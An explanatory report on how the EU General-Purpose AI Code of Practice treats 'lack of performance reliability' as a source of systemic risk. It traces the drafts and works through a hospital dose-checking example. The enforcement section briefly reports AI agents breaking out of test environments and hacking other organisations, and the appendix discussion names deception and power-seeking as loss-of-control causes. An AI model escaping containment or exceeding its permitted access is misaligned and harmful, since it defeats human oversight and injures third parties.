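# Lack of performance reliability as a risk in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

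## The Code of Practice and the legal meaning of systemic risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. It is meant to help them comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the companies with the most advanced models.

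That chapter lists "lack of performance reliability" among the model tendencies that may give rise to "systemic risk", a term from the AI Act. It is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, which are listed separately. The Code does not define performance reliability. A working definition is how consistently a model does a task correctly across repetitions, inputs and conditions. For example, a model lacks reliability if it totals an invoice correctly in the morning and gets the same invoice wrong in the afternoon. A company's obligations for such a model depend on the legal meaning of systemic risk.

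### Which models the rules cover

The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform many different tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Providers of most general-purpose models have fairly light duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. Heavier duties apply to providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from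 the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise on the Act.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations per second, would reach that total in just under twelve days. A company can contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm blog post, the company has to show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it.

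The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter doubted that the 10^25 threshold would remain suitable. In a statement included in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. Their examples of covered models in July 2025 were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years, and they urged the Commission to use its power to update the figure. The Act as consolidated to 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

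### What counts as a systemic risk

A model in this class can have many faults that are not systemic risks. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in several clauses, and on the definition's ordinary reading a risk must satisfy all of them.

A systemic risk must first be a risk, which Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A poor score on an arithmetic test is therefore part of a risk only when somebody can describe the harm that wrong arithmetic would cause and say something about how likely and severe it would be.

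The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose AI describe systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time" or from other models with an equivalent impact.

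The word "specific" can be read strictly or loosely. On a strict reading, it covers only dangers that arise at the frontier, such as help with a weapon that weaker models cannot give. A looser reading would also include familiar dangers that frontier capabilities make much larger. The chapter's drafters leaned towards the strict reading and asked the Commission to declare that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Unreliability is hard to fit within this requirement because weak models also make mistakes, and usually more of them.

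The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This impact can come from the models' reach, meaning roughly how widely people and businesses use them, or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Either is enough, so a risk from a model with few users can still qualify if its effects are grave enough. The effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a company has to consider them before any accident happens.

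Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the companies that integrate it into their own AI systems (downstream providers, under Article 3(68)), to the people who use those systems. If a hospital's note-taking software, a bank's help desk and a tax app all run on one model, a fault in the model can reach the customers of all three at once, whereas a bug in the hospital's own software affects only the hospital.

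The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, was the Act's first major revision, but it left these provisions (Articles 3(64), 3(65), 51 and 55) unchanged.

### Why the Code lists sources as well as risks

The main duty that the Code helps companies meet is in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (quoted from *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's reproduction of the article). A company that estimated the chance of a disaster without examining its possible causes would meet only part of this duty.

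Article 56, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, similarly says that codes of practice should cover the type and nature of systemic risks, "including their sources, where appropriate". The European Commission's *Recital 116* adds the aim of a "risk taxonomy" that also includes sources. The code's drafters therefore had a mandate to list sources, and the words "where appropriate" gave them some choice about which ones to include.

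Article 3 of the AI Act does not define "source". In the Code, a systemic risk source is a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or together with other factors. Worn brake pads are a source of risk in this sense. The risk is a crash, with its probability and severity, and the crash may never happen if the car isn't driven.

Three further terms sort the sources that concern a model:

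- A capability is something a model is able to do. A driver who can reverse a lorry with a trailer has a capability.
- A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, as distinct from the ability to do so. A driver who knows perfectly well how to use a handbrake, and forgets it one time in ten, has a propensity.
- An affordance is something that a model's surroundings allow it to do, through access, tools or permissions. For a driver, the keys to a fuel tanker are an affordance.

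The example of the forgetful driver shows why unreliability belongs among the propensities. A model that solves a problem in nine out of ten attempts has the capability to solve it. Its unreliability is a matter of how it tends to behave over many attempts, which an average score on a capability test can hide.

The Act itself also mentions reliability, but only in its preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and "are influenced by conditions of misuse, model reliability, model fairness and model security", among other factors such as autonomy and access to tools. This is the most plausible legal source of the Code's item, but the link is inferred from similar wording, and the recital uses the broader term "model reliability" rather than the Code's "performance reliability".

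The recital opens with harms: major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health, and the spread of false content. It closes with dangers that international work had already identified, such as biological weapons and offensive hacking. The sentence between these two groups lists reliability among the conditions that affect how large a risk is. The Code therefore follows a division that the legislators had already made when it includes reliability among the sources of risk but not among the mandatory risks. An unreliable model could still very well contribute to harms on the recital's list, such as a major accident or the spread of false content.

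Two limits apply to this. First, a recital guides the interpretation of an EU law but cannot create a duty by itself, so the binding rule remains Article 55(1)(b). Second, when there is doubt about Appendix 1 of the Code, which lists risks and their sources, signatories are to interpret it in good faith in light of the Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk". A company deciding how far to address a model's unreliability must therefore return to the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) and the argument over the word "specific" in it.

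### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. Those responsible for the Safety and Security chapter worked on it for nine months, through several rounds of drafts and comments from companies, civil society and other experts.

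Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The duties in Article 55 bind every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it signs. Under paragraph 2 of *Article 55*, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A company that refuses to sign is therefore not committed to using the Code's list of sources, but the law still requires it to assess the sources of systemic risk.

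Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (1 August 2025). Meta had announced that it would not sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in another way, according to the European Commission's signatory page (August 2025). xAI is still committed to the reliability item, which is in the chapter it signed.

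### Enforcement and revision as of December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls that year a grace period and notes that models on the market before the rules took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and have them recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

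The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December the Commission had opened neither, and a spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

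Lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers incidents that happen during testing. Article 3's exclusion of pre-market research models favours the companies, while Article 55(1)(b) favours the Commission because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development. A decision would show how early in a model's life the duty to assess risks begins, including for an unreliable model, although neither argument is about reliability in the sense of doing a task correctly time after time.

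The Code appears to be unchanged since July 2025, but the July 2026 amendments changed its supervision. The new version of Article 56(6) requires the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish its view of their adequacy. Official guidance on interpreting the Code has also begun to appear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report of 28 October, explains how to read Commitment 8, on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance the AI Office issues on the Act, so the AI Office could clarify the reliability item without redrafting it. The drafters recommended reviewing the text regularly, perhaps every two years, which would put the first review in the middle of 2027.

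## Where the Code lists lack of performance reliability

The final text of the chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists "lack of performance reliability" as item 6 of the ten model propensities in Appendix 1.3.2. The item has no explanation or example, although some nearby items have one. The next item, lawlessness, has a 27-word definition.

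The appendix describes the entries in its lists of sources as "non-exhaustive, potential systemic risk sources". "Potential" means that an unreliable model does not automatically present a systemic risk, and "non-exhaustive" means that a signatory may also have to consider propensities missing from the list. The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing an open set that is also "the minimum required". The list of propensities opens with "include". If the definition also covers that form of the word, which is the natural reading, a signatory can add to the ten propensities but cannot drop reliability.

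### How Appendix 1 is built

Appendix 1.1 names five types of risk: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It then gives examples for signatories to use when they compile a list of possible systemic risks. Appendix 1.2 describes the nature of systemic risks, starting from the tests in Article 3(65). Appendix 1.3 lists the sources: 14 capabilities, ten propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. Appendix 1.4 contains the four mandatory risks, which it calls specified systemic risks:

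- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials, for example by making them easier for malicious actors to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
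- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Performance reliability appears only in Appendix 1.3. The entry on loss of control uses the word "reliably", but to describe people's control over the model. A model that is easy to shut down can still add up an invoice incorrectly. The entry lists causes such as misalignment, deception and power-seeking, but not ordinary malfunction. The third draft of the Code had included "technical failures" among the causes.

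The clearest link between unreliability and the four specified risks is the word "accidents" in the first entry. A model that usually gives a laboratory the right instructions for handling a toxic compound, but occasionally gives the wrong ones, might enable such an accident. This link is an inference from the text, and at least one group of researchers did not make it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Code's capabilities and propensities under the four specified risks and puts reliability under none of them. The Code contains no such mapping, so this one is an expert judgement, and it uses a list of nine propensities that matches the third draft.

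### What "performance reliability" means

The glossary's closest entry to the term is "reproducibility", which concerns whether other researchers can obtain the same evaluation results. Unlike performance reliability, which is a quality of a model, reproducibility is a quality of a test.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January 2025 while the drafters were writing the Code, defines reliability as "An AI system's ability to consistently perform its intended function". The drafters knew the report, because the glossary of their third draft takes its definition of "fully open" models from it. They did not adopt its definition of reliability, and none of the drafts explains why. The definition would have fitted awkwardly into their list, because the report counts legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents as a reliability problem, while the Code lists hallucination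 separately.

The separate entries help to narrow the term, on the assumption that the drafters meant each one to add something:

- Hallucination, in the Code's wording, extends to producing misinformation and obscuring sources of information. A model can be unreliable without producing any false content, for example when it stops halfway through a task.
- Misalignment with human intent concerns a model whose behaviour serves something other than what people want from it. An unreliable model may attempt exactly the task that its user set and still get it wrong.
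- Discriminatory bias concerns unfair treatment of particular people or groups. Unreliable performance can affect everybody alike.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that fail when a user rewords a request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Suppose that a customer-service agent carries out the request in one wording but returns an error message and does nothing when given the other. This is a failure of reliability alone, because the agent has stated nothing false, pursued no goal of its own and singled out no group.

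With small changes, the example would also fall under other entries. If the agent said that it had cancelled the plan, it would also have hallucinated. If the failures clustered on phrases that non-native speakers tend to use, the case would also involve discriminatory bias.

Rabanser and colleagues found that inconsistent performance is common. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks for AI agents. They ran each task five times and, where possible, turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's output. For each task they calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1 on a task, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Scores were low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again.

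An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the formula measures only consistency. The Code's term presumably requires correctness as well, since it includes the word "performance". A model that never manages a task lacks the capability for it, and the Code lists capabilities separately.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency between runs;
- robustness when the wording, the tools or the data format changes;
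- predictability, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, meaning how often the agent breaks set rules and how severe the harm is when it does.

The phrase "performance reliability" easily covers consistency and robustness, but less clearly covers an agent's confidence in its own work. The severity of a failure seems to be part of the risk itself, since the AI Act defines risk partly by severity. The researchers, like the Code, treat misalignment separately from reliability. An agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration while pursuing goals that its users do not share.

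Prandi and colleagues offer one of the few published explanations of the Code's item: "Inconsistent or unpredictable behavior across similar inputs". They used a language model to label 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks according to the Code's categories. More than 36,000 questions received the reliability label, but the researchers headed their discussion of it "Ubiquitous but Undefined". One benchmark measured consistency on difficult problems, and another measured variation between academic subjects. None of the benchmarks systematically tested whether a model gives the same answer the next day, withstands small changes to its input, or performs as well when tasks become more complex.

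Their figures also show how hard it is to separate reliability from hallucination in practice. The language model gave 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, the hallucination label and 1,855 the reliability label, so at least 1,207 must have received both. It also marked 1,852 as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is implausible for an exam of expert knowledge and casts some doubt on the labelling. But the labels also overlap because a single wrong answer could come from missing knowledge, hallucination or unreliability, and an evaluator has to repeat or reword the question to find out which.

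### Related entries in the appendix

The last item in Appendix 1.3.3 is "inappropriate use of the model", for example in applications that do not match its "capabilities or propensities". Reliability is relevant here because it is one of those propensities. If a hospital lets a model that is right nine times out of ten set drug doses unsupervised, the application does not match the model's propensity. An accident could then come from both the model's inconsistency, which falls under item 6 of the propensities, and the hospital's decision to use it for this job, which falls under inappropriate use.

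Other items in Appendix 1.3.3 affect how much damage an unreliable model can do, including access to physical systems, the level of human oversight and the number of users. Rabanser and colleagues give a reason to consider oversight and reliability together. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but unacceptable when it works alone.

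Appendix 1.1 lists the harms, including major accidents and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure. If a model helps to run a power grid and sometimes misreads a sensor, the risk to assess is a blackout or an accident, and the model's unreliability is one source of that risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead has a section on "Reliability challenges" under the heading "Risks from malfunctions", with examples that range from fabricated legal citations to medical misdiagnoses. The Code has no heading for malfunctions, although one of its drafts came close to having one.

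### How the wording changed between drafts

The drafters published three drafts before the final text. The table shows what each version contained on reliability and the nearest related risks.

| Version | Reliability as a source | Related risks | Related affordance or other factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Lack of reliability and security" | Major accidents and critical infrastructure, which signatories "may" consider | None on model failures or unsuitable use |
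| Second draft, December 2024 | "Lack of reliability and security" | "Infrastructure and system reliability", which signatories commit to considering | "Model limitations, inadequacies, or potential failures" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | "Lack of performance reliability" | Major accidents and critical infrastructure, "for potential consideration" | "Inadequate use of model" |
| Final text, July 2025 | "lack of performance reliability" | Major accidents and critical infrastructure, which signatories "will draw upon" | "inappropriate use of the model" |

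The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, listed lack of reliability and security as one of seven "dangerous model propensities". It listed bias and confabulation (hallucination) separately. The pairing of reliability with security probably comes from recital 110 of the AI Act, which mentions both.

The first draft would have required companies to sort the dangerous propensities they identified into tiers of severity, including one for risk that would be intolerable without safeguards. A company that found that unreliability could lead to a systemic risk would therefore have had to decide how much unreliability was acceptable. In the next version, the drafters applied the tiers to the risks instead of the propensities.

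The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gave reliability its largest role. It kept lack of performance reliability among the propensities that signatories would commit to considering when they analysed risks. It also added "risks related to infrastructure and system reliability" as a category to consider when looking for systemic risks beyond the mandatory ones. This category included major accidents, harm from malfunctioning models, and "single points of failures" caused by dependence on a small number of models. For instance, if most of Europe's banks relied on one model, a single fault could interrupt payments across the continent.

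The draft would only have committed signatories to consider these risks, and no company ever signed it. In a note printed with the draft, the AI Office suggested that the lists of risks might eventually fit better in its own guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code.

The category lasted less than twelve weeks, from the second draft on 19 December 2024 to the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the category but kept major accidents and critical infrastructure as examples of other risks. It changed the propensity to "lack of performance reliability" and added "lack of infrastructure security" to the contextual factors. The most likely explanation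 is that the drafters wanted to separate how well a model does its tasks from how well a company protects it. The draft also replaced the entry on a model's limitations and potential failures with one on its inadequate use.

The drafters' published reasons only partly explain these changes. They wrote that they had narrowed the mandatory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws or other parts of the AI Act dealt better with some of the risks they had considered for the list. But "infrastructure and system reliability" had never been on the mandatory list. They explained that they wanted the list of other risks, which civil-society groups criticised as too weak, to leave room for companies to assess further risks in future. For the section on sources, they wrote only that they had refined it and added descriptions and examples where needed. They added none to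 the reliability item and did not explain its new wording.

The final text did not change that wording. The item moved from fifth to sixth because the drafters split misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values into separate entries. But they made the duty on other risks firmer, and signatories now "will draw upon" the examples in Appendix 1.1. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) single out this duty to analyse further risks, including major accidents, as particularly important to enforce. They also write that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, which is hard to reconcile with the separate list of four in Appendix 1.4.

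The redrafting mainly changes where a provider's analysis starts. The second draft would have required providers to consider malfunction and single points of failure by name as possible systemic risks. Under the final text, a provider starts from a harm, such as a major accident, and considers the model's unreliability as a possible source of that harm. The five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 are broad enough to include the harm from a widespread malfunction, but the provider has to make that connection itself.

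## How an unreliable model is assessed under the Code

A signatory must carry out a full systemic-risk assessment before it places a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must also repeat the assessment when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a material change in the model's propensities.

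An invented example shows how these steps apply to an unreliable model. A software company has built a tool on a signatory's general-purpose model, and many hospitals across the EU use it to check drug doses, 1,000,000 times a day. One check in 10,000 is wrong, which makes 100 errors a day. Hospital staff catch 95% of them, and the other five, the "steady errors", reach patients.

In the "faulty update" scenario, the signatory updates the model, which then gets every check for one class of drugs wrong. The class makes up 1% of the volume, so the model makes 10,000 of these errors a day. If staff still catch 95% of them, 500 a day reach patients.

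Both cases fit the working definition of unreliability, because the model's performance varies between similar checks in one case and between drug classes and versions in the other. If the updated model gives the right answer when somebody rewords the request, it has not lost the capability, and the fault lies in its propensity.

### Identifying the risk

Measure 2.1 has two tracks. The four specified risks go on every signatory's list automatically. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, in three steps that Samwald and colleagues set out:

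1. It lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, based on the five types in Appendix 1.1.
2. It analyses their characteristics, such as their nature (Appendix 1.2) and their sources (Appendix 1.3).
3. It uses this analysis to identify which of them are systemic.

In the hospital example, the provider would list medication accidents as the risk, under public health or safety. It would consider the model's unreliability in the second step, as a source of that risk. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly tells providers to consider propensities as well as capabilities, and gives hallucination as its example.

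A signatory that does not list medication accidents as a risk will not go on to consider what might cause them. The Code makes this omission less likely by requiring signatories to consider incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office when they compile the list. Its recitals add that signatories should extrapolate from current adoption rates, so a dose-checking tool on trial in three hospitals could matter before it reaches a million checks a day.

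Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, which repeat the legal definition of systemic risk, and six contributing ones. The table applies them to the example. The verdicts are this report's own analysis, since the Code has no worked examples.

| Characteristic | Steady errors | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Essential: specific to high-impact capabilities | Fails on a strict reading, unclear on a loose one | Fails on a strict reading, unclear on a loose one |
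| Essential: significant impact on the Union market | Unclear | Probably passes |
| Essential: impact can propagate at scale across the value chain | Probably passes | Passes |
| Contributing: grows with capabilities or may emerge at the frontier | Unclear | Unclear |
| Contributing: grows with the model's reach | Passes | Passes |
| Contributing: can materialise rapidly | Fails | Passes |
| Contributing: can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Fails | Unclear |
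| Contributing: difficult or impossible to reverse | Passes in part | Passes in part |
| Contributing: a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Fails | Passes |

The faulty update lets through 100 times as many errors in a day, but it is no closer to meeting the specificity test, which concerns a risk's source rather than its size. Weaker models also get doses wrong, and any software company can release a bad update.

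The argument for a looser reading is that hospitals hand over a million dose checks a day only because the most advanced models are so good. High-impact capabilities would then cause the exposure to errors, though not the errors themselves. This argument is fairly weak for dose checks, which a much smaller model might handle. It would be stronger for a task that only frontier models can do, such as managing a patient's whole treatment.

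It is unclear whether the steady errors have a significant impact, because the Code sets no threshold. Five uncaught errors a day add up to about 1,800 a year, but many may be harmless. If 20 errors a day reached patients before the hospitals bought the tool, the tool prevents 15 a day, and neither the Act's definition nor Appendix 1.2 specifies whether a signatory should count the five remaining errors or the improvement. There is a stronger case that the faulty update has a significant impact, particularly if the drugs are blood thinners or others for which a wrong dose can kill.

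The faulty update also propagates in the plainest sense, passing from the signatory through the software company to every hospital at once. The steady errors reach hospitals by the same route, but as separate mistakes that each affect a single patient, so a sceptic could say that they do not propagate.

Several of the contributing characteristics can be argued either way. More capable models usually make fewer mistakes, but people also trust them with more. The signatory can withdraw a bad update within hours, but any deaths the update has caused are irreversible. If hospitals switch off the tool and suddenly have to check a million doses by hand, that could set off a chain reaction.

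The Code does not specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs, and having more of them probably cannot make up for a missing essential characteristic. On the strict reading, a signatory could therefore drop medication accidents from its list. On the loose reading, it should probably keep them because of the faulty update, though the steady errors alone would still be borderline.

### Analysing the risk

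If the signatory keeps the risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to develop scenarios in which the risk might materialise. In one scenario, a ward could give the wrong dose after an update that nobody tested on dose checks. The signatory then gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as hospitals' past error rates, and works out how harm could occur.

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" gives providers some room to skip propensities. But the evaluation methods must also suit the risk, and testing the model's best performance would be a poor way to assess the risk of medication accidents.

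The Code's evaluation rules are partly suited to assessing reliability. Signatories must bring out the full range of a model's capabilities and propensities, and their tests must match its expected use. An evaluator assessing a weapons risk mainly wants to know whether the model can succeed at all, perhaps after many attempts, whereas one assessing dose checks needs to know how the model ordinarily performs and what its worst failures are. The glossary mentions repeating evaluations under different conditions as one way to show that results are sound, which would also produce evidence about reliability.

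Detecting rare errors requires large tests. At one error in 10,000, a test of 1,000 checks would find no errors about 90% of the time. The signatory would need around 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The faulty update is much easier to detect, because 1,000 randomly chosen checks would include about ten from the affected drug class, and the model would get all of them wrong.

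But the signatory still has to test dose checks, and general benchmarks are a poor substitute for that test. In the study by Prandi and colleagues, 77% of the questions labelled as relevant to reliability came from one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, which may be a number or a verbal rating such as "moderate". Suppose that one uncaught error in 100 seriously injures a patient. The steady errors would injure about 18 people a year. A faulty update lasting two days would injure ten, but if such an update had a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected number of injuries would be only 0.5 a year. On these invented figures, the steady errors do more harm on average, although the faulty update looks more like a systemic risk under Appendix 1.2.

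Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to keep gathering information about the model's propensities and effects after release, for example through user feedback and incident forms. If the signatory ran the dose-checking tool, it would have to monitor the model inside the tool. Here another company runs it, so the signatory depends largely on that company and the hospitals to report errors.

A death would also bring the model to the AI Office's attention, because Measure 9.3 normally requires a signatory to report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, even indirectly. The measure does not expressly limit this duty to risks the signatory has already identified as systemic, although the recitals tie all the measures to systemic risk. The signatory must then consider the incident in later assessments, and could add back a risk it had dropped from its list.

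### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory sets criteria for each identified risk and applies them with a safety margin. In the hospital example, the margin should allow for changes in human oversight. If staff came to trust the tool and caught only 90% of its errors instead of 95%, twice as many would reach patients.

The criteria are normally "risk tiers", which the signatory must define by the model's capabilities and may also define by its propensities. Tiers based on capabilities work well for misuse, because a more capable model can usually give an attacker more help, but they work badly for unreliability, because a more capable model would sit in a higher tier even if it made fewer dose errors. This criticism is an inference from the wording of the measure.

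For risks outside the specified four, the Code lets a signatory use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For medication accidents, the signatory could require no more than one wrong check in 100,000 for any drug class, and test this before every update. For the four specified risks, an error rate can only supplement a tier based on capabilities.

Measure 4.2 allows the signatory to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must take appropriate measures, such as restricting the model's licence, withdrawing the model or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. For instance, it could forbid dose checks without a pharmacist's approval, or withdraw the faulty version and restore the old one.

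The signatory records all this in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe:

- how the signatory looked for risks of the types in Appendix 1.1;
- its assumptions about how people would use the model and build it into other systems;
- its risk estimates and the relevant evaluation results;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

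Five samples would show almost nothing about the steady errors, since the chance that any of them contained an error would be about 0.05%. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The description of the search is likely to be more useful, because it could show whether the signatory considered medication accidents and, if so, why it dropped them.

When a deliberate change to a model requires a new Model Report, the signatory must finish the report and the full assessment before releasing the change. But this duty applies only if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds. A signatory that has not noticed the fault in its update may have no such grounds. The Code also requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points the signatory chooses during the model's life. These could catch the fault if they included dose checks.

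### When unreliability contributes to a specified risk

The Code treats all four specified risks as systemic, so a signatory does not have to show that they are. If a model's mistakes could enable a biological accident, for example, the signatory must analyse that risk without first having to establish its specificity. The signatory's evaluations and scenarios are the natural place to consider unreliability.

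Loss of control is a less obvious case. People arguably cannot "reliably" shut down a model that ignores one stop command in 10,000, although a second command would usually solve the problem. Unreliability could matter more when a company uses one model to oversee others, because misbehaviour goes undetected each time the overseeing model misses a warning sign. Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe any use of the model to oversee other models.

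Unreliability can also make a specified risk smaller. If an attacker needs a model to get 20 steps right and it has a 95% chance of success at each, the whole sequence works only 36% of the time. The attacker can retry, which weakens this protection. Unreliability could still lower the risk of a biological attack while raising the risk of a biological accident, and the Code puts both under one heading.

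### Models that count as similarly safe

Appendix 2.2 lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular systemic risk. The signatory can then skip some duties, such as the external evaluation of that risk. Three conditions apply:

- The signatory foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
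- The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or other characteristics that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The benchmark condition makes sense for misuse, because a model that scores lower on a test of weapons knowledge is probably less useful to an attacker. For unreliability, a lower score can indicate greater risk. On a benchmark of dose checks, the faulty update would reduce the model's accuracy from 99.99% to about 98.99%, and the worse model would satisfy the condition, though this too is an inference from the text. A signatory could avoid the problem by choosing a benchmark that counts errors, on which a lower score is better.

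The condition on known differences solves part of the problem. A signatory that sees the drop in accuracy cannot call the updated model similarly safe, because the drop is a known difference in the model's propensities. But the signatory may not know of any difference if it has never measured reliability. The appendix requires a safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement errors and missing information about the reference model, but it does not expressly require a reliability test.

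### What signatories have published

The public frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic do not list reliability as a systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. It describes a process for identifying systemic risks but covers only the four categories that the Code specifies. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for three of them and calls its approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, "exploratory".

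OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Scattered dose errors would not meet this threshold unless OpenAI treated them as one incident. If one uncaught error in 100 were fatal, even the faulty update would have to continue for more than ten days to meet it. But the threshold is only one part of a broader definition based on "severe harm".

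OpenAI's risk tiers mention reliability mainly as something that makes a model more dangerous. The middle tier for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably evade detection" and reliably completes complex software projects. One example in the middle tier for cyber offence is a model that operates consistently. Because the tiers measure capabilities, an unreliable model would tend to fall into a lower one.

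The framework also differs from the Code on when to update a Model Report. Under the Code, a signatory can skip the six-monthly update for its most capable models if their "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. OpenAI's exception mentions only capabilities. A model that became less reliable but no less capable could therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the Code's, although a serious incident could still lead to an update.

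Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation. The company says it also studies other risks, including discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but does not name reliability among them.

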